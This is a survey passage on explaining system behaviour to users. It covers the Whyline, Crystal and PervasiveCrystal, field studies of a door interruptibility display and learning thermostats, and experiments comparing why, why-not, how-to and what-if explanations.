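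*LLM as an Execution Estimator* (Pei, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that answers the Whyline's basic question, why a variable has its present value, by identifying the step that set it. The tool traces the programmer's own code but not the libraries, where tracing is slow or impossible, and uses a language model to infer the missing steps. On three benchmarks with 8,300 dependences in all, it was right 80.3%, 91.1% and 98.3% of the time, compared with 39.0%, 82.0% and 59.9% for the best competing tools. Tracing only part of the execution makes it easier to ask such questions about longer and more complicated programs, but because some steps are inferred, an answer may include one that never happened.

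Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, studied what happens when such explanations are poor. They asked three language models to explain why a test had failed, using 12 defects and 93 combinations of evidence. The evidence could include the code, the failing test, the error message and slices from a traced run. Code and tests improved the explanations most, while very large collections of evidence made them vague. The models then tried to repair the programs using the explanations. The worst explanations could lead to fewer successful repairs than no explanation. A programmer might be more sceptical than a model, but the result is a reason not to value an explanation merely because it answers the question.

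### Crystal and the word processor

The Whyline's users worked with code. In 2006, between the Alice and Java versions, Myers, Weitzman and colleagues brought the idea to end users in *Answering Why and Why Not Questions in User Interfaces*. They built Crystal, a framework for writing applications that can explain their own behaviour, and used it to make a text editor with some of the automatic features of Microsoft Word.

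One of those features was AutoCorrect, Bellotti and Edwards's example of poor design. When Crystal's editor changes "Teh" to "The", the user can point at the word, press F1 and choose a question about the change. A window explains that an option for replacing text is switched on. The editor also opens the settings and outlines the checkbox and the menu item that leads to it in red. The text helps the user understand the change, which addresses what Norman calls the gulf of evaluation, while the outlines show where to change the setting, which addresses his gulf of execution.

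Crystal records commands, which are much larger units than the steps in a Java trace. Many editors already keep a list of commands so that users can undo them. Crystal adds the settings on which each command depended and the button or key that triggered it. It also stores old values with their times, so it can report that an option was off when the user typed a word, even if it is on now. The list includes commands that had no effect, such as copying with nothing selected, so that Crystal can answer "why not" questions. Programmers leave out events that need no explanation, such as a "b" appearing after the user types one. Adding the questions to the sample editor took about 10% more code.

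This lets Crystal explain the editor's behaviour in terms that users already know, but it relies on the assumption that everything the editor does is intentional. If a programmer's mistake caused the odd behaviour, the explanation would not help.

Myers and colleagues tested the editor with 20 people who had little or no experience of Word. Half used the editor with the questions and half used it without them. They were given six tasks involving common annoyances, such as stopping automatic capitalisation or explaining why the "Paste" command was greyed out. Participants with the questions completed 5.60 tasks on average, against 4.20 for the others. They averaged 91 seconds per completed task, compared with 138 seconds, though this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .06).

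The higher completion rate is convincing evidence that Crystal was better than no help. The explanations may not have been responsible, though, because the red outlines alone could have guided someone to the right checkbox. One task involved styles that inherit settings from one another, and the researchers doubted that Crystal had taught anyone how this inheritance works. People can act successfully on an answer without gaining a structural mental model, and they may then be no better prepared for the next unexpected behavior.

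### PervasiveCrystal and the room

*PervasiveCrystal* (Vermeulen, Vanderhulst and colleagues, 2010) adapted the approach from word processors, which can keep one list of commands on one computer, to rooms with sensors, where the relevant events come from several devices. Developers had written the rooms' behaviour as rules. Under each rule, the system performs an action when a particular event occurs and a condition holds. Developers also label each rule with the events that its action might cause, and can supply an inverse action that undoes it.

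In the researchers' scenario, a museum visitor waves at a screen to start a film, and the lights go out. He opens a menu on a handheld guide and asks why. The system looks for a recent rule whose label mentions the lights going out, and finds that the start of a film triggered it. It then looks for what started the film, and finds that a camera had detected motion. The answer gives both causes, with buttons for turning the lights back on or opening a panel of light controls.

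Later the visitor waves and no film plays. To answer a "why not" question, the system checks rules that could have started the film for a false condition or an event that never occurred. It correctly reports that no motion was sensed, but the visitor has to discover for himself that someone has unplugged the camera. He can also press a button to play the film anyway, which provides some of the correction and control that Bellotti and Edwards had asked for.

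Vermeulen and colleagues assumed that developers would label their rules correctly. If a label is wrong, the system can give a clear but false explanation of why the lights went out. The Whyline does not have this weakness.

Five volunteers, four of whom had programming experience, tried an early version in an interactive museum room. They had to explain and control three situations involving music and films. All five found the causes. Three controlled the room without help, and the other two needed a few hints. The menu filled up quickly when the motion sensor fired repeatedly, and people could not predict what buttons labelled "undo" and "do" would affect. The researchers later replaced these labels with specific ones such as "Stop video". The pilot shows that people could use the questions, but it had no comparison group to measure how much the questions helped.

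### When nobody wrote the rule

Vermeulen and colleagues stated that PervasiveCrystal could not handle programs that learn from data, such as decision trees and neural networks. The difficulty lies in the content of the recorded steps, since recording them is no harder than for any other program.

Suppose the phone that mistook a radio for a conversation had a naive Bayes classifier that classified the sound as talking rather than music after multiplying a ratio of 3 for silence by one half for pitch. A tool like the Whyline could trace the silent ringer back to the inferred meeting, then to the category "talking", and then to the numbers 3 and one half. A programmer wrote correct instructions for multiplying and comparing the numbers, but nobody chose the numbers, which a training procedure computed from all the recorded samples together.

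Slicing is useful because it leaves out most of the program. This kind of classifier uses every feature to compute every result, so a slice leaves out almost nothing. A decision tree is easier to trace, since each input passes through only some of its tests, but the threshold in each test still comes from the training data.

"Why not" questions also become harder to answer. In the text field example, a single condition kept line 3 from running: the field was disabled. The phone would have chosen music if the ratio for silence had been below 2, if the ratio for pitch had been below one third, or if both had been slightly lower, so none of these can be singled out as the reason. Ko and Myers had found a milder form of this problem in ordinary code, where questions about complicated numerical expressions produced equally complicated answers. Their later work left open how a tool could explain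 why a whole number was not less than zero.

Even after finding the numbers, the phone's owner would not know how to fix them. Reducing the 3 to 1.9 would make the phone classify this sound as music, but it would also affect how the phone classifies every other sound, including real conversations. Researchers did later produce why and why-not answers from decision trees, and let people ask why a classifier had filed an email in a particular folder. They had to decide which numbers to show and how to describe them so that someone who had never trained a classifier could use them.

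## Field studies of an office door display and a learning thermostat

Most of the tests described so far lasted no more than two hours, which is too short to show how a mental model develops in everyday use. In *How it Works* (2007), Tullio, Dey and colleagues followed office workers for six weeks. Screens on four managers' doors showed a learned system's estimates of how interruptible each manager was, and the researchers repeatedly asked the managers' staff how they thought the screens worked.

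### The door display

The managers and their staff worked in a university's human resources department, on tasks such as payroll and benefits. None of them knew anything about programming or machine learning. Before the study, staff who were deciding whether to interrupt a manager checked whether the door was open and then listened for talking. If they heard any, they considered who was inside and how urgent their own business was.

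The estimates came from a separate statistical model for each manager. For three months, a program asked each manager once an hour how interruptible they were. Software on the manager's computer also collected data on keyboard and mouse use, open windows, nearby wireless access points and sound. A toolkit called Subtle turned these data into candidate features, such as whether a reading was above a threshold. It removed features that were noisy or duplicated others, then searched for the set that best predicted the manager's reports. The researchers stopped the training before they put up the screens, so they could compare people's beliefs with a system that stayed the same.

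The models matched between 93.8% and 98.2% of the managers' reports. Tullio and colleagues calculated these figures using ten-fold cross-validation, splitting the reports into ten parts and testing each part with a model trained on the other nine. Each manager had supplied between 58 and 163 reports. One manager gave the same answer in about 86% of reports, so a screen that never changed would have been right that often.

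The staff were less impressed. Their agreement with the estimate averaged only 2.75 out of 5 in 43 short surveys completed at the doors. They often complained that the system could not detect whether the manager was in the room, so it sometimes showed a manager as interruptible when the office was empty. The managers presumably answered the hourly question only when they were at their computers, so the accuracy figures could not have reflected this fault.

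Each screen showed a colour between red, for very uninterruptible, and green, for very interruptible. Yellow meant that, according to the model, the person was equally likely to be interruptible or not. Staff in one building saw only the colour, while staff in the other also saw up to three of the features that had contributed most to the current estimate, with descriptions such as "talking detected".

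The researchers limited this explanation to features that were both important and understandable, because some learned features reflected small quirks in one manager's data and were hard to interpret. For one manager, the displayed features alone predicted 86.5% of the reports, compared with 98.2% for the full model. The screen also didn't show how the features combined or how the system had learned to use them.

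### What the staff believed

Tullio and colleagues interviewed eight staff members once before the screens went up and four times afterwards, about a week apart. They asked the staff what the system sensed, which inputs mattered most, how it combined them and whether their explanation matched what they had seen.

People's beliefs about which inputs the system used became more accurate, mainly because they dropped wrong ones. They named fewer inputs as the weeks passed, while the average number of correct ones barely changed, from 2.1 in the first week to 2.0 in the last. Their reasons for dropping an input were not always good. One person correctly ruled out cameras, but on the grounds that they were "too Big Brother". Another wrongly ruled out sound because the screen had not changed after she talked with her manager in the office.

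Participants' ideas about how the system combined its inputs hardly changed. Two people imagined a series of rules, such as showing red if the manager was on the phone and otherwise checking for voices. Two thought the system recognised what the manager was doing and looked it up in a ranked list of activities, where writing a large report might come above reading email. Three thought it compared current activity with average levels from the training period, which was closest to the truth. The remaining participant believed the manager set the colour by hand.

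Several people had arrived at simple machine-learning ideas without technical vocabulary. One described a decision tree as a series of branches that depended on yes-or-no answers, and another spoke of a "baseline" for normal activity. Tullio and colleagues suggested that designers could choose algorithms close to what people already imagine, or present a complex algorithm in a simplified form.

When the screen showed red although the manager was free, the participant who believed that the manager set the colour by hand assumed that the manager had finished a task and not yet pressed the key. This participant was in the group that saw the features, and took them to be the manager's justification for the colour, so a broadly accurate explanation supported a false mental model.

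Seeing the features made no significant difference to people's beliefs about the inputs, and it seemed unrelated to the kind of model they held. Two of the three people who thought in terms of averages had seen only the colours. People who learned about a new input from the screen had usually stopped mentioning it by the following week, except for sound. Tullio and colleagues thought that the features were too low-level to change anyone's overall understanding of the system, because a list of inputs does not show how a system uses them. Later experiments with music recommenders tested whether teaching people directly how the system used its inputs would work better.

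The researchers' interpretation is plausible, but their comparison was too weak to confirm it. Only four people saw each version, and the two groups worked in different buildings for different managers, whose models had learned different features, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The staff also had little reason to study the screens, since people reported relying on them in only nine of the 43 surveys. The study does show that someone can see a system's real features for weeks and still misunderstand it, but eight people are too few to show how common this is or whether a better display would prevent it.

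### Why old models survive

Tullio and colleagues drew on the work of Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied the operators of complex machinery, to explain why the models were so stable. Moray proposed in 1987 that operators build a reduced model of a machine that accounts for most of the behaviour they see. He called this a homomorphism, a mathematical term for a mapping that can merge several elements into one while preserving the relations between them. For example, someone might merge typing, mouse movement and switching between windows into "working", and believe that working turns the screen red. In *A lattice theory approach to the structure of mental models* (1990), Moray represented such models as networks of causes, in which errors arise when the links differ from those in the real system.

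When a reduced mental model fails, the person who holds it can break a merged idea into its parts and understand the system better. But people who have used a model successfully for a long time tend to fit the failure into the model they already have, which Moray called "cognitive lockup". For example, one participant explained the wrong colour by assuming that the manager had not yet pressed a key, and so kept believing that the display was controlled manually. Another participant saw a screen flicker between colours and added a "confused" state to their model.

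Tullio and colleagues were wary of applying this theory to their participants, because Moray was writing about experts and several of the staff had little confidence in their own models. A simpler explanation is that the screens seldom gave people evidence against any particular model. If a screen was red while the manager was free, the cause could have been a bad rule, an unusual average or a key that nobody had pressed.

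People can also keep a wrong model because it works well enough. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) found that many people misunderstood even an ordinary thermostat, a much simpler device than the door display, and described two rival theories of how it works. In the feedback theory, which engineers consider essentially correct, the thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat the furnace produces, as a tap controls water. Someone who holds the valve theory and comes home to a cold house will therefore turn the dial far up to heat it faster, although the furnace runs at the same rate whatever the setting.

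Kempton estimated that roughly 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. Two of the 12 Michigan residents in his detailed interviews gave the full theory, and at least three more gave part of it. In two other small studies, 24% to 62% of people expected a higher setting to heat a house faster, depending on the group and the question.

One of the Michigan residents, whom Kempton called Bill, compared the thermostat to a car's gas pedal. During the interview, Bill remembered that his parents' furnace turned itself on and off at night, and suggested that some thermostats were sophisticated enough to regulate themselves. Seven months later, he said he had forgotten this idea and had probably gone back to using his thermostat as before. Although Bill had no long training as an operator, he treated the conflicting evidence as a special case, much as Moray would have predicted.

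The valve theory also correctly implies that turning the heat down at night saves fuel, although the real reason is that a cooler house loses less heat through its walls. One woman's husband reasoned from the feedback theory that reheating the house in the morning would cancel out the savings. His model of the thermostat was more accurate, but he had no model of heat loss. Kempton concluded that converting everyone to the feedback theory might waste more energy than it saved.

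This complicates the case for explaining how systems work, because a more accurate structural model can lead to worse decisions if it leaves out something relevant. But Kempton also reported that people chose the feedback theory on their own when they could see the heating system operate.

Researchers cannot easily identify these theories from behaviour alone. Kempton had automatic records from a New Jersey house where someone changed the thermostat at least hourly whenever anyone seemed to be awake. This would fit the valve theory, but he had not interviewed the residents and admitted that they might have been fighting over the temperature. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* added evidence on Kempton's theory from a year of radiator settings in 47 flats. In about a quarter of the households, residents rarely or never touched the controls, so researchers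 could infer little about their beliefs from the settings.

### Living with a thermostat that learns

A learning thermostat is harder to understand because the same adjustment can have different effects later. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 American households that had installed the original Nest, the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. Ten of the households also kept diaries for three weeks. The Nest took about a week to build a schedule from people's temperature changes, then kept revising it. Another feature, Auto-Away, adjusted the temperature to save energy when a motion sensor had detected nobody for about two hours. Neither feature came with an explanation of what it was doing.

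Most participants liked the Nest overall, chiefly because it was attractive and they could control it from a phone. Nine people said it remembered their settings well enough, while eight found that the learning did not work well. A common problem was that the Nest could not distinguish a lasting preference from a temporary one. One man turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting and disliked the heat, and the Nest began to repeat the change. He had been happy with the thermostat in February, but by August he was thinking of removing it.

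Another participant called the Nest "arrogant" because it moved away from the temperature they had chosen for the evening, and wondered whether there was a setting to make it less so. Many others worked around the problem by watching the schedule and deleting entries they didn't want, and some wrote the whole schedule themselves. One man erased everything after a week of playing with the controls, then limited himself to three adjustments a day to give the Nest a clearer pattern. When it later stopped learning, he suspected he had caused this by deleting some temporary settings and said it was probably his own fault, as Norman's landlady blamed herself for the jammed filing cabinet.

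Auto-Away caused similar confusion. One man was working at home when the temperature rose to about 80 degrees Fahrenheit because the Nest had classified the home as empty. He turned the feature off but, unsure whether this would solve the problem, walked past the sensor once an hour for the next six hours. A week later he found that the air conditioning had been running all day in an empty home. He still left Auto-Away off, because he expected it to make the same mistake again.

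Some people did revise their models. One man thought Auto-Away had stopped coming on because he had corrected it too often when he was at home. Months later he decided instead that the thermostat was badly placed to detect movement. He had more opportunity to test his ideas than the office workers, who could only watch a screen respond to someone else, and more reason to care about the answer.

Yang and Newman observed that people seldom wanted to understand the thermostat until something went wrong. They proposed "incidental intelligibility", which means putting small explanations into tasks people are already doing. For instance, when someone turns down a Nest, it might display a note that it will repeat the change tomorrow. They also proposed "exception flagging", which would let people mark an adjustment that the system should not learn from. This could have helped the man with the visiting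 daughter, though Yang and Newman recognised that people may not know at the time that an action is exceptional. It would not have satisfied the person who wanted the evening temperature left alone. One design rule for a later text classifier was that the system must always honour a user's feedback.

Yang and Newman did not test their proposals, and their study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that explanations would have prevented the problems. They also could not check people's theories as thoroughly as Tullio and colleagues had, because Nest's manufacturer had not published details of the learning algorithm, so the man who blamed himself may have been right about the deleted settings. Of the 19 people mainly responsible for the thermostats, 18 were men, and participants tended to be affluent and technically skilled. Their confusion suggests that less technical owners would also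 struggle, but the study cannot reliably estimate how many.

Even so, both field studies found things that a single laboratory session would miss. People forgot some facts within a week, and one satisfied owner had changed his mind six months later. Testing whether one kind of explanation works better than another requires more people using the same system, with only the explanation changed.

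## An experiment comparing why, why-not, how-to and what-if explanations

*Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009) reports two experiments with 211 people. The researchers showed each participant how a small classifier behaved, varied the kind of explanation provided, and then tested what the participant had learned. The explanations answered one of four questions: why the system did something, why it did not do something else, how to get it to do a particular thing, and what it would do if its inputs were different. Lim and colleagues generated all four kinds of explanation from a decision tree learned from data, whereas the Whyline had answered why and why-not questions about code written by a person.

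### Four explanations from one tree

The classifier in the first experiment was an exercise detector, which inferred from a few readings whether someone was exercising. A simplified tree for such a device, with invented thresholds, might look like this:

```
1   if body temperature is above 37.5 °C
2       if heart rate is above 100
3           exercising
4       otherwise
5           not exercising
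6   otherwise
7       if pace is above 5 km/h
8           exercising
9       otherwise
10          not exercising
```

The training procedure builds a tree from examples whose correct answers are known. It finds the single test that best separates the exercising examples from the rest, splits the examples by that test, and repeats the search within each part. To classify a new case, the program starts at line 1 and follows the branches that fit until it reaches an outcome. Suppose the wearer has a temperature of 36.8, a heart rate of 80 and a pace of 3. The temperature fails the test in line 1 and the pace fails the test in line 7, so the program reaches "not exercising" without using the heart rate.

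A why explanation lists the conditions along that path: the wearer is not exercising because her temperature is not above 37.5 and her pace is not above 5. This explanation is sound because the program applied both tests, but incomplete because it leaves out the other half of the tree.

To produce a why-not explanation, the program must search the paths it did not take. Two paths lead to "exercising". One requires a temperature above 37.5 and a heart rate above 100, and the wearer meets neither condition. The other requires a temperature no higher than 37.5 and a pace above 5, and she meets only the temperature condition. The program picks the path with the fewest failed conditions, here the second, and reports that her temperature is not above 37.5, as the path requires, but her pace is not above 5.

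For a how-to explanation, the program works backwards from the outcome the user wants and collects the paths that lead to it. The wearer could get "exercising" with a high temperature and a fast heart rate, or with a normal temperature and a fast pace. If she says that her temperature will stay the same, the program can drop the paths that conflict with that. A what-if explanation is the easiest to compute, because the program only has to run the tree again after the user changes one or more inputs. With a pace of 6, for example, it outputs "exercising" without giving a reason.

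Decision trees suit these questions better than naive Bayes does, because the program can point to the separate tests that a case failed. But someone still has to decide what counts as the "nearest" alternative. Counting failed conditions treats a pace of 4.9 and a pace of zero as equally far from 5, and it ignores whether the user could change those conditions. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) addresses this problem with a program that explains rule-based smart rooms. The program prefers changes that the user can control. It then ranks the candidates by how many changes they involve, how recently the relevant states last occurred, how much else in the room they would alter, and how unusual the states are. In one example, Alice wants her living room dark but finds the lamp on when she walks in. The sun and the time of day can't be changed, so the program explains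 that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty. This is correct, but it is of little use to Alice if she wants to stay in the room.

### What people learned

Lim and colleagues' participants each studied 24 examples of the system's inputs and outputs. Some saw only the examples, while others also received one of the four kinds of explanation. Everyone then filled in missing values in 15 test cases. Participants also gave reasons for what the system did, and the researchers graded these for correctness. The reasons are the more demanding measure, because someone can fill in a correct outcome by guessing or remembering a similar example.

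Fifty-three people took part in the experiment with the exercise detector. Their existing ideas about what exercise does to the body interfered with the results. A participant who already believes that a racing heart means exercise may answer from that belief, regardless of what the tree does or which explanation she has read. Lim and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 158 people learned a system with abstract inputs that meant nothing to them.

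People who received why explanations answered 80.0% of the 15 test cases correctly, compared with 74.2% for people who received why-not explanations and 61.7% for people who received none. These percentages are roughly 12, 11 and 9 correct answers. People with why explanations were even further ahead in giving fully correct reasons. Many people with why-not explanations could predict the system's behavior fairly well but could not accurately say how it worked.

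The why explanations also led to stronger feelings of trust, but people took longer with them. Reading a why explanation may have made people study each example more closely, in which case some of the benefit came from the added attention rather than the explanation's content. A control group that spent the same time on the examples alone would have helped to separate the two. The extra time is also a drawback on a phone that someone glances at between meetings.

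The results for how-to and what-if explanations were weak. A what-if answer gives an outcome without a reason, so it is much like one more example, and participants already had 24. To learn more from it, they would have had to choose revealing inputs, for instance by changing one reading at a time. The weak result for how-to explanations is harder to explain, since they can include the same thresholds as why explanations. However, people still have to work out how the listed conditions relate to the example in front of them. The task may also have put both kinds at a disadvantage, because participants were learning a fixed rule from examples and had no goal of their own. The phone's owner, who wants her ringer to stay on tomorrow, would find a how-to answer more useful.

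### Were the two answers equivalent?

Lim and colleagues considered why and why-not explanations logically equivalent, so they needed another way to account for the difference in people's reasons. The exercise example partly supports their view, because both answers mention only the wearer's temperature and pace. But the answers support different rules, neither of which follows from the other. The wearer can conclude from the why explanation that a normal temperature and a slow pace always produce "not exercising", and from the why-not explanation that a normal temperature and a fast pace produce "exercising".

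In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) defined a why explanation as a smallest set of input values that guarantees the outcome, whatever the other inputs are. "Smallest" means that dropping any value would remove the guarantee. They defined a why-not explanation as a smallest set of inputs that someone could change to get a different outcome. They proved that every why explanation is a minimal hitting set of all the why-not explanations, meaning that it includes at least one input from each of them and no unnecessary inputs. They also proved that every why-not explanation is a minimal hitting set of all the why explanations.

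Under these definitions, the wearer's case has two why-not explanations. One changes her pace, and the other changes both her temperature and her heart rate. Changing her temperature alone would not be enough, because the program would then check her heart rate, which is 80, and still classify her as not exercising. A why explanation must therefore include her pace and either her temperature or her heart rate. This gives two why explanations, but the path through the tree shows only the one with pace and temperature. Her slow pace and low heart rate are also sufficient, although the program never checked her heart rate.

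Someone with the full list of why-not explanations could thus work out every why explanation. Someone who knows only that a faster pace would have changed the result can work out that pace belongs in every why explanation, but not which other conditions go with it. The equivalence holds between complete sets of explanations, but Lim and colleagues showed only the nearest alternative path. Reporting the condition that the case shares with that path, here the normal temperature, supplies some of the missing information.

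The gap also shrinks as participants see more examples. In a tree this small, every path is the nearest alternative for some case, so a participant who sees enough cases will read why-not explanations about different parts of the tree. By the end, the two groups could have received nearly the same information in different forms. In a larger tree, some paths might never be the nearest alternative to any case the user encounters, and why-not explanations would not show them.

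Lim and colleagues' explanation was that people failed to join the two conditions in a why-not answer, which fits the results well. Suppose a participant reads that the temperature was not above 37.5 and the pace was not above 5, and remembers only the condition about pace. She will believe that a fast pace means exercising and a slow pace means not exercising. If each of the three readings is either high or low, there are eight possible combinations, and her rule gives the right outcome for six of them, so she would do well at filling in blanks even though she would give poor reasons.

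But the experiment can't show that this happened. Participants may also have struggled with the negatives, or with imagining a path the program did not take. The missing alternatives could also have led people to give incomplete reasons, even if they joined the conditions correctly. Lim and colleagues could have tested these possibilities by showing some participants every alternative path, and others a why-not answer explicitly stating that both conditions were necessary.

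### Prior knowledge, errors and personal stake

The abstract inputs kept prior knowledge from affecting the results, but they also removed most of the reasons people want explanations in everyday life. Participants had nothing to gain or lose from the system's output. The system always followed its decision tree, so they had no mistakes to diagnose, whereas the phone's owner wants an explanation because the phone got something wrong.

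Celar and Byrne (2023) examined all of these conditions in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*. They compared causal explanations, which correspond to why answers, with counterfactual explanations, which resemble why-not answers because they describe how changing the inputs would have changed the outcome. In the familiar version, an app decided whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. One causal explanation was "Zoe was under the limit because she drank few units", and the matching counterfactual was that she would have been over it if she had drunk more. The unfamiliar version used the same cases and logic but relabelled everything, so that the app decided whether chemicals were safe to handle.

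In the first experiment, 177 people studied 16 cases with explanations and then predicted the app's decisions on 16 new ones. They were right 66% of the time about alcohol and 56% about chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing. They rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful, but the explanations did not make their predictions more accurate.

Celar and Byrne then asked 173 other people to imagine that the data described themselves, and to decide whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time, people who had read counterfactual explanations made more accurate decisions overall. Counterfactuals did better in eight of the 16 cases and causal explanations in six. Counterfactuals helped more when the actual outcome was good, and causal explanations helped more when it was bad. In both situations the better explanation was the one that mentioned the danger, so what people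 learned may have depended more on the word "over" than on whether the explanation was causal or counterfactual.

In two final experiments, Celar and Byrne reversed all the app's decisions and explanations, so that it was wrong every time. People's answers then matched the app's in only 42% to 43% of the alcohol cases, compared with 52% to 53% of the chemical cases. They trusted what they knew about drinking over what the app showed them. The form of explanation made no difference. The results suggest why the exercise detector was a poor choice for the first experiment in 2009, since prior knowledge raises scores when a system's decisions match common sense and lowers them when they don't. The results are less informative about diagnosis, because an app that is always wrong presents a different problem from a phone that is only sometimes wrong.

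People may also use explanations differently when they expect mistakes. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which everyone used the same predictive model, but one group believed it was less accurate. Counterfactual explanations improved performance, most of all in the group that expected errors. People who believed the model was highly accurate may have accepted its predictions without thinking much about the explanations. Lim and colleagues' participants had no reason to expect errors, because they were learning a system and not checking its output.

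### Whether later comparisons agree

The later experiments broadly support the finding that some explanations are better than none. They don't reproduce the advantage of why over why-not explanations, and some suggest the opposite.

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, used the alcohol app that Celar and Byrne later adapted. Their 127 participants judged 40 cases with feedback and 40 without it. Accuracy across both parts was 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% with a bare statement of the outcome. Only the difference between the counterfactual explanations and the bare statement was statistically significant. Participants also found counterfactual explanations more satisfying than causal ones and trusted them more, with average trust scores of 26.15 for counterfactual and 20.21 for causal explanations. Lim and colleagues, by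 contrast, had found the strongest trust among people given why explanations.

Most of this disagreement probably comes from differences in what the explanations contained. A why explanation in the 2009 experiments gave the path with its thresholds, a general rule that people can apply to the next case. Warren and colleagues' causal explanations named a single value, as in "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". Participants could already see that value, so the explanation only drew their attention to it. The counterfactual version, that he would have been under the limit with 3 units, showed roughly where the boundary lay. Celar and Byrne replaced the exact numbers with "few" and "more", which made the content of the two forms more similar, and found no difference in people's predictions of the app. Comparing why and why-not explanations is therefore of little use unless researchers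 also report how much of the system's reasoning each one includes.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) varied this amount directly in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*. They randomly assigned 236 people to groups and asked them to estimate house prices with a model's help. One group received point counterfactuals, which describe a single altered house that the model would have priced differently. Another received interval counterfactuals, which give a lower and an upper bound for each feature, much as a path through a decision tree does. A third received an importance score for each feature, and a fourth received no explanation.

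Only the people with interval counterfactuals estimated prices significantly better than those with no explanation. They also chose more often to let the model set the price when they could see all the details of a house. These results favour explanations that cover a range of cases, but the evidence is modest, because the groups with different explanations did not differ significantly from one another and the advantage of point counterfactuals over no explanation was close to significant (p = .079). After the explanations and predictions were removed, no group was better than any other at guessing what the model would predict. Lim and colleagues found a lasting benefit on that kind of test, but their participants were learning a much simpler system. A price that depends on ten features is closer to what people face outside a laboratory, so this result is reason to doubt that the 2009 scores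 would hold for larger models.

A tree's size could also change which explanation is better. The trees in the 2009 experiments were tiny, so a why explanation listed only a few conditions. A tree trained on years of phone data might apply a dozen tests before reaching an outcome, and the phone's owner would have to read all of them. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) compares full explanations with shorter, contrastive ones for programs that choose actions based on stored goals, beliefs and preferences. A contrastive explanation answers "why did you do this instead of that?" and leaves out every reason that applies equally to both actions. In 1,000 randomly generated programs, full explanations grew with the size of the reasoning, but the typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer once the full one had more than about ten parts.

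The same work includes a survey of 104 people, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Those who received contrastive explanations trusted the systems about half a point more, on a five-point scale, than those who received full ones. They felt they understood the system better in only one of six scenarios, and the survey did not test their actual understanding. Full explanations were no better than no explanation, and in two scenarios they made people less likely to believe that the system had acted correctly. Lim and colleagues found the opposite with decision trees small enough to explain in one line.

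Trapp and colleagues studied which explanations people prefer, rather than which they learn from. They asked 17 people to rank explanations of confusing events in smart rooms, such as a speaker that would not turn off, and found no clear overall favourite. Participants rated the language of causal explanations much more highly, at 4.24 out of 5 compared with 2.94, and preferred these explanations under time pressure. They preferred counterfactuals when they wanted to change something and the explanation mentioned a change they could make. These findings are tentative because there were so few participants, all recruited through personal contacts, but they fit the idea that how-to and what-if answers did badly in the 2009 experiment partly because its participants did not want anything from the system. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*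 (2025), counterfactuals came closest to improving people's accuracy but did not clearly differ from other kinds of help, and some people found them harder to understand.

A why-not explanation can also fail by addressing an alternative the person never considered. The 2009 experiments avoided this because their system had so few possible outputs that participants could hardly be wondering about a different one. In the pancake survey, one contrastive explanation gave the reason the robot had flipped the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. Most people preferred the full explanation, probably because tossing had not occurred to them and the shorter version left out that the pancake was ready to be flipped. A program can avoid this problem by letting people name the alternative, as the Whyline's menus did, or by predicting what they are likely to have misunderstood. According to *Why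 Someone Asked "Why"* (2026), Buçinca and colleagues found in 2025 that contrastive explanations improved people's own decisions, especially when designers had fitted the explanations to the misconceptions they expected users to have.

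## Which questions people ask of context-aware applications

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose which explanation each participant read, but the designer of a real application has to find out which questions its users would ask. Lim and Dey studied these questions in *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (2009), using scenarios about four applications. Their first experiment asked people what they wanted to know in those situations, and their second measured demand for each type of explanation. They then built a toolkit to generate the answers and used it in Laksa, a phone prototype, to see how people used those answers.

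### The list of explanation types

Lim and Dey sorted people's questions by the information people wanted. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) describes the resulting categories as covering an application's inputs and outputs, its reasoning (why, how, why not, what else and what if), how certain it was, and how to control it. Lim and Dey settled on eight types in the toolkit, and Laksa added a ninth, a description of the terms on the screen. The table applies these types to a phone that marks its owner as in a meeting whenever she is in her office and it detects talking.

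| Type | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What | What has the phone inferred? | You are in a meeting. |
| Why | Why did it infer that? | You are in your office and it detected talking. |
| Why not | Why didn't it infer that I was free? | It detected talking. |
| How to | When would it infer that I was free? | When you are out of your office, or it detects no talking. |
| What if | What if I turned off the radio? | You would be free. |
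| Inputs | What information is it using? | Place: office. Sound: talking. |
| Outputs | What else could it infer? | In a meeting or free. |
| Certainty | How sure is it? | 56% sure that the sound is talking. |
| Description | What does "talking" mean? | Speech picked up by the microphone. |

Control, which had its own category in 2009, is missing from this list. For Laksa, Lim and Dey instead used control as a criterion for the other types, offering an explanation only if users could act on it by improving Laksa or changing their own behaviour. They also left out trivial questions, such as why the ringer was not in some other mode, since the owner sets the ringer by hand.

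The wording of a question doesn't always show which type of explanation someone wants. Lim, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Why these Explanations?*, pointed out that a person who asks "why" may only want to see the current inputs. People can also use different types of explanation for the same purpose. To find out how a phone application would behave in a new situation, some people asked a what-if question, while others acted out the situation and then asked why. How often people request each type is therefore only a rough guide to what they need.

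Lim and Dey also examined how demand for explanations changed with circumstances, such as how the application behaved and how much was at stake. In later studies, participants used Laksa's explanations most when it did something unexpected, and the designers Liao and colleagues interviewed gave questions about a system's performance low priority when its decisions were less critical.

### The Intelligibility Toolkit

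Without a toolkit, developers would have to work out how to extract each type of explanation from their own application. The Intelligibility Toolkit, which Lim and Dey published in 2010, generates all eight types automatically from four kinds of model: rules, decision trees, naive Bayes and hidden Markov models.

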